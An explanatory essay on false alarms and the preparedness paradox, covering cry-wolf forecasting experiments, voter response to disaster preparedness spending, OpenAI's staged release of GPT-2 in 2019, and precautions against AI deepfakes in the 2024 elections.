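Laboratory experiments can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to manage a town's roads through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

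A computerised aid told participants when to salt. It used the correct threshold of 20% for some and 10%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the participants who received the advice also saw the probability of frost. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the results for 354 participants. The costs below are expected costs, calculated for each decision from the probability of frost that night rather than from whether frost came.

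| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without advice | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Participants did worst when the aid advised salting almost every night, a cry-wolf effect. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but made no statistically reliable difference to their trust, their decisions or how far they followed the advice. Stating the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, it cut the cost by $59 a night and made people noticeably more likely to follow the advice.

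None of the participants did especially well. Following the aid's advice at the 20% threshold would have cost $920 a night. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, which is less than the average participant spent without seeing the probability. In an earlier version of the game, participants followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. Explaining how the aid worked did not help.

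Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or took the risk. The loss occurred in half the rounds on average, but its probability varied by round. Each student saw the probability, a recommendation, both, or neither.

When protection cost 75 tokens, a student's best choice was to take the risk unless a forecast gave good reason to pay. Probabilities were better than recommendations at persuading students to switch from the choice that was best without a forecast, while recommendations were better at persuading them to stay with it. Bolton and Katok think that a recommendation to switch, given without a probability, sounds certain, so people lose faith in it when the loss does not occur. Giving students both kept most of the benefits of each.

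Forecasters should therefore say what to do and how likely the harm is. If they say "There is a 30% chance of frost, and salting is worth the money above 20%," people know in advance that most such warnings will be followed by a mild night. A mild night is then much weaker evidence that the forecaster was wrong.

Low probabilities are an exception. LeClerc found that when the chance of frost was roughly 17% to 23%, and salting was still the better choice, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a predicted temperature. They apparently considered a one-in-five chance too small to act on. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, expensive protection was worth buying only when the probability was above 75%, so students never had good reason to pay that much to avoid an unlikely loss.

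### Near misses and outcome bias

Escaping harm after a warning can also mislead people about the hazard itself. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. They asked people to make hypothetical decisions about buying flood insurance or evacuating before a hurricane. Those who had read about earlier near misses seemed to mistake good luck for resilience, and they were less willing to protect themselves even when the researchers stated the probability of damage.

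*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), by the same researchers, showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the escape. People took more risks afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Most of the decisions were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants, but the finding suggests that officials can encourage precautions after an escape by publishing evidence of how close the harm came. This is honest only if the harm did come close, and after the Fort Dix outbreak nobody could have shown that the rest of the country had narrowly escaped.

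Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, affects the reputation of the person who ordered a precaution. In Baron and Hershey's five studies, students judged medical choices and gambles for money, knowing that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The outcome influenced even the judgments of students who, when asked, said it should not count.

In their gambling experiments, Baron and Hershey sometimes told the students what the rejected option would have produced, and the students rated a decision more highly when that option had turned out badly. A successful precaution may not get this higher rating, because the rejected option is doing nothing, and nobody sees how badly that would have turned out.

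No one in these experiments was shown a precaution that had prevented a harm and then asked whether they still believed in the danger. Researchers could test the preparedness paradox directly with three groups. The first would hear only the original forecast, the second would also learn that an expensive precaution was taken and no harm followed, and the third would learn all of this plus what happened to a similar place that took no precaution. If the paradox holds, the second group will think the danger much less likely than the first group does, and the gap will be larger than the few percentage points that Bayes' rule usually allows.

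### Do voters reward prevention?

If people undervalue precautions whose success they can't see, politicians may have little reason to pay for them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for evidence of this in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined election results from almost every county with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness spending included flood control, beach erosion protection and hurricane planning.

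The regression compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings and the county's previous vote. This separated the effect of increased spending from lasting differences between counties, such as how Republican or flood-prone they are. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

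Federal budgets also favored relief, with the government spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on it between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness. Federal disaster officials told Healy and Malhotra that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims.

### What a dollar of preparation saved

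To find out whether this neglect was costly, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness had prevented. Counties that received 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Average damage was $47.0 billion per term, and preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million. The calculation is then

damage avoided: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

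extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

saving per dollar: 49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37

That covers a single four-year term, but a levee lasts longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that preparations lose 6% of their value each year, or 17% and 26% over four years. Adding up the savings from all future terms gives

$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is an estimate, though people often quote it as a measured fact. The margin of error in the underlying estimate alone allows anything from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that if the government has already built the most valuable levees, the next one will save less. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) puts the savings found in American studies of federal programmes, including Healy and Malhotra's, at between $1.15 and $7 per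 dollar. Even at the bottom of that range, the programmes would have narrowly paid for themselves.

The estimate nevertheless shows how repeated cases can reveal averted harm. Across thousands of counties and several elections, the places that had prepared more suffered less than expected from their own history, even though nobody can identify the flood that a particular grant prevented.

### Why the votes may not follow

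Healy and Malhotra list several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. One, which is very close to the preparedness paradox, is that people can't observe how bad a disaster would have been without the spending. They also considered whether voters are shortsighted or a president leaves office before the benefits appear, but found little support for either idea. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, and large projects did no better than small ones.

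Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but they gave no detectable reward for relief that went to the community, such as grants for clearing debris. People can see cleared streets, so the invisibility of the benefit can't fully explain why voters didn't reward preparedness. They may just like receiving money. That weakens the study as evidence for the preparedness paradox, although presidents still gained few votes by preparing.

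In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that votes are a poor guide to what people want. In 2021 they asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief afterwards, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Even among Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrusted the government, majorities chose prevention. Support remained strong in a second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent.

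People sometimes tell interviewers what sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues tested how firm these opinions were. They warned respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes, and gave some of them arguments for both sides. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who read only the arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who also read the arguments for relief. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Outside the survey, ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

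Earlier research supports this. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparation, a far higher share than the government spends. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that their study attributed opposition to a lack of information, not a lack of experience with disasters. People who had been through more disasters did not favor preparation any more than others did.

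The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear that anyone has paid for it. Disaster relief arrives when reporters are already there, whereas a flood-control grant may never make the news. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. A survey that describes a governor's record gives respondents the information that most voters lack at a real election.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their preparations, so voters don't get the chance to reward them.

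These surveys ask about prevention in general and leave out the situation that matters most after a false alarm, when people are asked to pay for a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash is unlikely if, among other conditions, the spending is not wasteful. But when no disaster follows, people usually argue about whether the spending was wasteful.

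Voters sometimes judge preparation when it has visibly failed. Gilens and colleagues describe a survey in a large American city that flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood more or less prepared, and those views were related to opposition to the mayor. A politician may therefore lose votes when defences fail without gaining any when they work. This gives politicians some reason to prepare, but mainly for disasters likely to strike while they are in office.

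### Threats with no track record

In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average respondent's county had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. People there know that tornadoes exist, and a false alarm is no evidence against that. When a threat is new, one alarm may be most of the evidence the public has about both the danger and the people warning of it. A single false alarm could then damage trust more than another false tornado warning does in Alabama. The fall in French flu vaccination after 2009 is consistent with this, though it may have other causes.

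The relief people feel after a false tornado warning may not extend to larger precautions either, because sheltering is only a minor inconvenience. Unused vaccine cost France hundreds of millions of euros, and some of the children who received Pandemrix developed narcolepsy. Tornado surveys also measure whether households take shelter, whereas officials decide on stockpiles and safety rules, and they respond to budgets, critics and their own impressions of what voters want.

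The advice to state a probability carries over better, although nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that happen once in a century. Meteorologists, by contrast, can check whether frost follows 30% of their 30% forecasts, and the students in the salting game could see each night whether the forecast had succeeded. For rare events, a forecaster can still say beforehand how likely the harm is and what result would count against the warning, which at least prevents either side from changing the claim afterwards.

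Rare threats fall into the range where LeClerc found that stating the probability discouraged worthwhile precautions. He suggests telling people how much higher the risk is than usual. For example, he cites an estimate that a smoker's risk of lung cancer is only about 1.25%, but almost six times a non-smoker's. He also warns that such comparisons can frighten people into precautions they don't need. And they require a usual rate, which exists for October snow but not for a capability that no earlier AI model had.

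## OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that could write passable news stories. It warned that people might use the program to deceive others, a danger that had no track record. Nine months later it published the full version, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it adds a likely next word and repeats the process, so it can continue for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. In OpenAI's best-known example, someone typed two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes,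 and GPT-2 continued the story with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects it often did badly, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which listed four possible malicious uses: generating misleading news, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the larger versions of the model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it.

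In its announcement, OpenAI gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for the delay, described the decision as an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in the announcement, but by November The Verge had attributed the stronger claim to OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

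The paraphrase has some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse evidently thinks publishing it is too risky for the moment. But the paraphrase turns a tentative judgement into a confident one, which looks much more foolish when no harm follows. Britain's planning figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths was misread in the same way. OpenAI was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because in February it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but gave no timetable for publishing what it had withheld, and it did not call the policy a "staged release" until May.

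Toby Shevlane reconstructed the decision in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, including OpenAI staff. One senior employee remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good it had become. People who heard about the model in 2018 had told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November.

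The staff also had a reason for the delay that did not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was. They expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted the field to practise holding something back before doing so became important. The same employee said that publication habits had to start changing "when it will seem like a big joke", or nobody would be ready when it mattered. Competition added some urgency, because in January 2019 Google researchers had named writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for their own model, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way.

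The delay was both a precaution against misuse of GPT-2 and practice for releasing later models. It could be useful as practice even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI's announcement gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model, and the public judged the decision on that basis.

### Four sizes in nine months

In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions of a model first and watches how people use them before publishing more.

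| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, a better detector |

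In August OpenAI said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a finding by one of its research partners could change the plan. Neither changed it, and OpenAI published the full model in November. Other groups had published larger models by then, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. A senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also influenced the decision.

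### What the follow-up report measured

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the findings of OpenAI and its partners. To look for misuse, they monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no one doing it. Those discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Some talked about using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI and its partners found no code or instructions for doing so.

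The monitoring could only cover people who plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues say they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they report that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Their firmest conclusion was that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than OpenAI had thought.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their first survey, a person picked out the most readable of the model's articles, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the second survey, no person selected the articles. They gave three versions of GPT-2 the first sentence of a Times report on a seized North Korean cargo ship, filtered out stray advertisements automatically, and showed each version's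 articles to 200 people. Average credibility scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant.

Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected "fake news", but none said they doubted a human had written what they read. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. The second survey included no real article for comparison, so the scores show how the models ranked but not how close their articles came to real journalism.

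OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one. This is reasonable once the 774-million-parameter version is public, because the full model adds little to it. But a developer who only compares each model with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter version, more than four times its lead over the 774-million-parameter version.

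Detection became harder as the models grew. A simple detector correctly classified 88% of texts when the machine-written ones came from the smallest model, but only 74% when they came from the largest. A better detector reached about 95%. That sounds high, but half of the test texts were machine-written, and on a real website the proportion may be far lower. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It then flags

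machine-written posts: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

human posts: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged posts, about 16%, are machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would be about 91%, which helps explain why OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, including jihadist and white supremacist texts. The resulting models wrote fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing as machine-written. The researchers argued that such a detector could still be useful, because even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same account would be good grounds for suspicion. Two other partners, the universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias in the model's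 output and how to detect specially trained versions.

These experiments confirmed that GPT-2 could produce text that people believed and that was hard to filter out, but they did not show that a shortage of text was holding propagandists back. Solaiman and colleagues reported that large platforms catch abuse mainly through signals other than the text, such as many accounts sharing one internet address. They found this somewhat reassuring, because making posts easier to write would not by itself get a campaign past those checks.

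### The case against OpenAI

Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the model, at a time when it was raising money and moving away from being a non-profit. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create them because none existed (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). That is a reason to run the experiment publicly, but it doesn't explain why reporters had to see the model first. Even Oren Etzioni, whose research institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

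The interviews suggest that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried and also wanted to shape the public discussion. Shevlane adds that any company that warns its model can do something new and dangerous will arouse suspicion, because the warning is also a claim to have made a breakthrough.

Advocates of open research objected that OpenAI had denied access to the people best able to find countermeasures. Only four outside organisations had partnerships to study the larger models. Vanya Cohen, who helped build a copy of GPT-2 at Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by similar models. OpenAI had published about 250,000 sample texts per model for people building detectors. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that releasing models can help defenders, but replied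 that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable.

Shevlane doubts that better detectors would solve the problem, because websites would have to pay for them and readers would have to care about the results. He still thinks that OpenAI weakened its policy by giving researchers so little access. Two groups could not get the access they needed to study GPT-2, so they trained similar models themselves. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, reached users in 2020 through an online interface, which let outsiders study it without being able to copy it.

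Other critics saw too little evidence of danger. According to Wikipedia's *GPT-2* article, Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip company NVIDIA, said that nothing showed GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, and called the refusal to publish "malicious BS". An open letter in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. Researchers also complained that GPT-2 was only a small advance on earlier models and too erratic to be useful for propaganda.

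Jeremy Howard noted the day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), that OpenAI had never claimed to be certain, although he went on to set out the case for release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This answers the comparison with Photoshop, which still takes skill and time for each picture. But the critics were right that in February OpenAI could offer little beyond sample texts and a plausible argument. The reader surveys later gave the worry some support.

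### The copies

The most practical criticism was that others could easily reproduce GPT-2. A professor at New York University said one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Within seven months, several groups had built similar models.

| Month in 2019 | Who | Model | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Grover, which specialises in news articles | Smaller versions and the training code, then the largest version in September |
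| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | An attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | Not the large model |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | A copy of the full GPT-2 | The whole model |
| August | NVIDIA | Megatron, with 8.3 billion parameters | Training code only |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | The whole model |

The restriction itself encouraged some attempts to copy GPT-2. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had surrounded the model with mystique, which made copying it "much cooler". He announced that he would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and explained the possible misuses in detail, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, conceded to him that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little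 direct harm, but argued that AI developers should be able to take their time over a release without others forcing them to hurry. Leahy agreed at once and held back his model, which turned out to be much worse than the original.

Google supplied free computing for several of the copies, including those by Leahy and the Brown students. Shevlane thinks the company wanted researchers to get used to its specialised chips. The Brown project used computing worth $500,000, most of it wasted on unsuccessful variations. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have made the copy for less than $10,000.

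OpenAI replied that it had only ever hoped to slow copying. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model. Several companies, including Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA, held back their own large models, some out of deference to OpenAI and others to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane calls the policy a partial success and estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the full GPT-2.

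### Why nothing happened

The later part of 2019 offers a rough test of whether the delay prevented serious misuse. From late August, anyone could download the Brown students' copy or the 774-million-parameter version, whose output readers found almost as credible as the full model's. If the lack of a good model had been the only thing preventing a wave of fake news or spam, some of it should have begun to appear. OpenAI was still watching for it and saw none in the eleven weeks before it published the full model.

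The lack of observed misuse in autumn 2019 is only modest evidence that the threat was small, because there had been little time to build the model into a working spam or propaganda operation and the most capable users were the hardest to observe. The evidence that the delay averted harm is even weaker, since there is no known case of someone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 and gave up because the large version was unavailable.

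The evidence best fits a threat that was real but smaller than feared. GPT-2 could mislead readers, but it needed human supervision to do so reliably. The amateurs who talked about misusing it lacked the skill, while a well-funded government could have trained its own model. The announcement was probably close to a false alarm about GPT-2 in particular.

The decision could still have been reasonable. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it can publish a withheld one later, so a short delay makes sense when the danger is uncertain and waiting does little harm. This delay cost far less than 94 million doses of vaccine. But researchers had to wait for the larger models or spend money duplicating them, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute the forum talk about misuse to the press coverage of OpenAI's warning. The decision also hurt OpenAI's reputation, and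 critics have since used GPT-2 to dismiss later warnings about AI.

### Wrong or early?

OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading. Shevlane puts the 2019 cost of the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000. By June 2024 it was about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), and much larger models were free to download. Anyone can now generate convincing text in bulk, so delays like the one in 2019 could only have postponed this.

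It is less clear whether the feared harm has followed on a matching scale. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation, one part of that harm, as a critical risk. This is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because a company that sells language models benefits from a lower rating, and a change of category does not measure harm. The 2024 elections are a more direct test of the fear about disinformation.

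OpenAI's warning was early about what the technology could do, but its claims about how much damage would follow remain unproven. Even calling it early is generous, because OpenAI set no date by which harm should appear and named no result that would count against the forecast, so the warning can never be shown to be wrong.

Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, conceded much of this in a retrospective five years later, after he had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. In the passage that Willison quotes, Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. He concluded that it is better to promote a few policies that would be useful in any future than to design rules around one confident prediction. He had become wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers, partly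 because governments rarely give up powers. But he still supported a less noticed recommendation in the 2019 announcement, that governments should track what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

Clark's caution about licences is not an argument against the GPT-2 delay, because the delay was voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time. If anything, the episode supports his preference for monitoring, since better information about who was building similar models and who wanted to misuse them would have helped OpenAI decide how long to wait.

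OpenAI gave a different account of its caution over GPT-2 in March 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed that caution to the company's earlier expectation that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, would arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI said it now expected gradual progress. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he argued that the caution had not been excessive and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned at each stage, as it says it does with its models now.

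The record mostly supports Brundage's account of the method. From May 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, watched for misuse and reported what it found. But he was defending his own work, and the interviews with his former colleagues partly support the company's version. Some of them wanted to be more careful than GPT-2 alone required because they were preparing for more powerful models.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI is improving exponentially, so anyone who decides that OpenAI merely looked silly in 2019, and therefore waits for visible effects before acting, will act too late. His argument against waiting is sound, but it applies to every possible danger, so it doesn't help a developer choose which ones justify holding back a model.

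## Precautions against AI fakes in the 2024 elections

The worry behind the delay of GPT-2 returned in 2024, when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. By then AI tools could imitate voices and faces, as well as write news stories. Technology companies, American states and a federal regulator took precautions. Researchers later found fairly few fakes and could not show that AI had changed the result of any election.

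### What people feared

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term global risk. It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many people expected the American presidential race to be the "first AI election". Experts warned of fabricated evidence of fraud and a flood of deepfakes, realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened. American intelligence officials declassified reports that foreign influence operations were already experimenting with the technology.

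Two recordings gave people concrete examples of the fakes they feared. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) describes audio from Slovakia's September 2023 election in which a leading candidate seemed to claim that he would rig the vote. In January 2024, an automated phone call in Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

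Some researchers expected much less. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It thought the effect on particular results was limited so far, and worried more about harassment and a more polarised public debate. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in 2023 that AI would not bring a wave of political misinformation. They reasoned that AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but that the hard part is getting people to see them. The 2024 elections tested these two opposing forecasts, although the pessimists rarely said how much disruption they expected.

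### The precautions

On 16 February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that they promised "reasonable precautions" against AI content that deliberately tricks voters. They agreed to develop detection tools, trace the origin of such content and educate the public. The number of signatories eventually reached 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

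Eight days before the accord, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law restricting automated calls. The ruling clarified an existing power, as the commission had enforced rules against deceptive robocalls for years. It fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million.

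Most state laws only required political advertisers to disclose that they had used AI, but Texas banned deceptive political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election.

Companies also restricted their own products. Meta blocked its image generator from depicting the main American candidates and made advertisers disclose some uses of AI in political advertisements. Late in the campaign, Google and OpenAI limited which election questions their chatbots would answer.

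### Three counts of the fakes

In the British election of July 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes that they could confirm, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They found far more in the American campaign, though Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes their description of the volume as "still relatively moderate". In later evidence to the British Parliament, the Institute said AI had not meaningfully affected results that year because false statements by politicians and influencers were much more common than AI fakes, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

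This method misses fakes that circulated in private messages and any that nobody recognised as AI-generated. Sam Stockwell, the lead researcher, wanted the law to give researchers access to more of the platforms' data. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) calls for platforms to provide access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide database. Half involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, by hiring a video editor or a voice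 actor.

WIRED's database contained only cases that someone had noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have many gaps, but point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries over a longer period. Their cost estimate is more convincing for a single fake than for thousands. A thousand different recordings would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but only $1,000 at the magician's price of $1 each. That saving matters only if whoever makes the recordings can also get them to voters.

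In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that independent fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during that year's major elections. He concluded that the risks had not "materialize[d] in a significant way". But Meta was assessing its own performance, fact-checkers rate only some posts, and the percentage does not show how many people saw each fake.

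All three counts suggest that AI fakes were a small part of the false information in circulation. They are much weaker evidence of how the fakes affected votes, because one fake released just before a close election could do more damage than a thousand that nobody believed.

### Was the danger overstated, or did the precautions work?

Limits on AI generators do nothing to stop cheap fakes, which people make with ordinary editing or actors. In the American campaign, cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI fakes, according to News Literacy Project figures cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common. People who wanted to mislead voters were therefore using methods other than AI. Two of the most prominent falsehoods of the American campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little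 help from AI.

The supply of false material was already large, which counts heavily against the claim that the precautions averted a disaster. Any AI fakes they stopped would have added to that supply. Those fakes might still have done extra harm if they were more persuasive than false material made without AI, but nobody has shown that they were.

The best evidence for the precautions is Meta's count of blocked attempts. In the month before election day, its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates, or about 20,000 a day. Some users may have wanted something harmless, such as a birthday card, some may have tried many times, and others could have turned to a different tool. Still, if one request in a thousand came from someone who would otherwise have published a deceptive picture, Meta prevented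 590 such pictures, though most would probably have attracted little attention. The count does not separate malicious requests from harmless ones, so it is not a measure of how much harm Meta averted.

Platforms with weaker rules might serve as a comparison group. Clegg reports that some influence operations moved much of their activity to such platforms, and that videos American intelligence linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. He had an interest in making Meta's rivals look careless, and X had signed the same accord. If he is right, Meta's precautions protected its own users but moved part of the problem elsewhere. Nobody has shown that those videos changed the election result either, which again suggests that the danger was limited.

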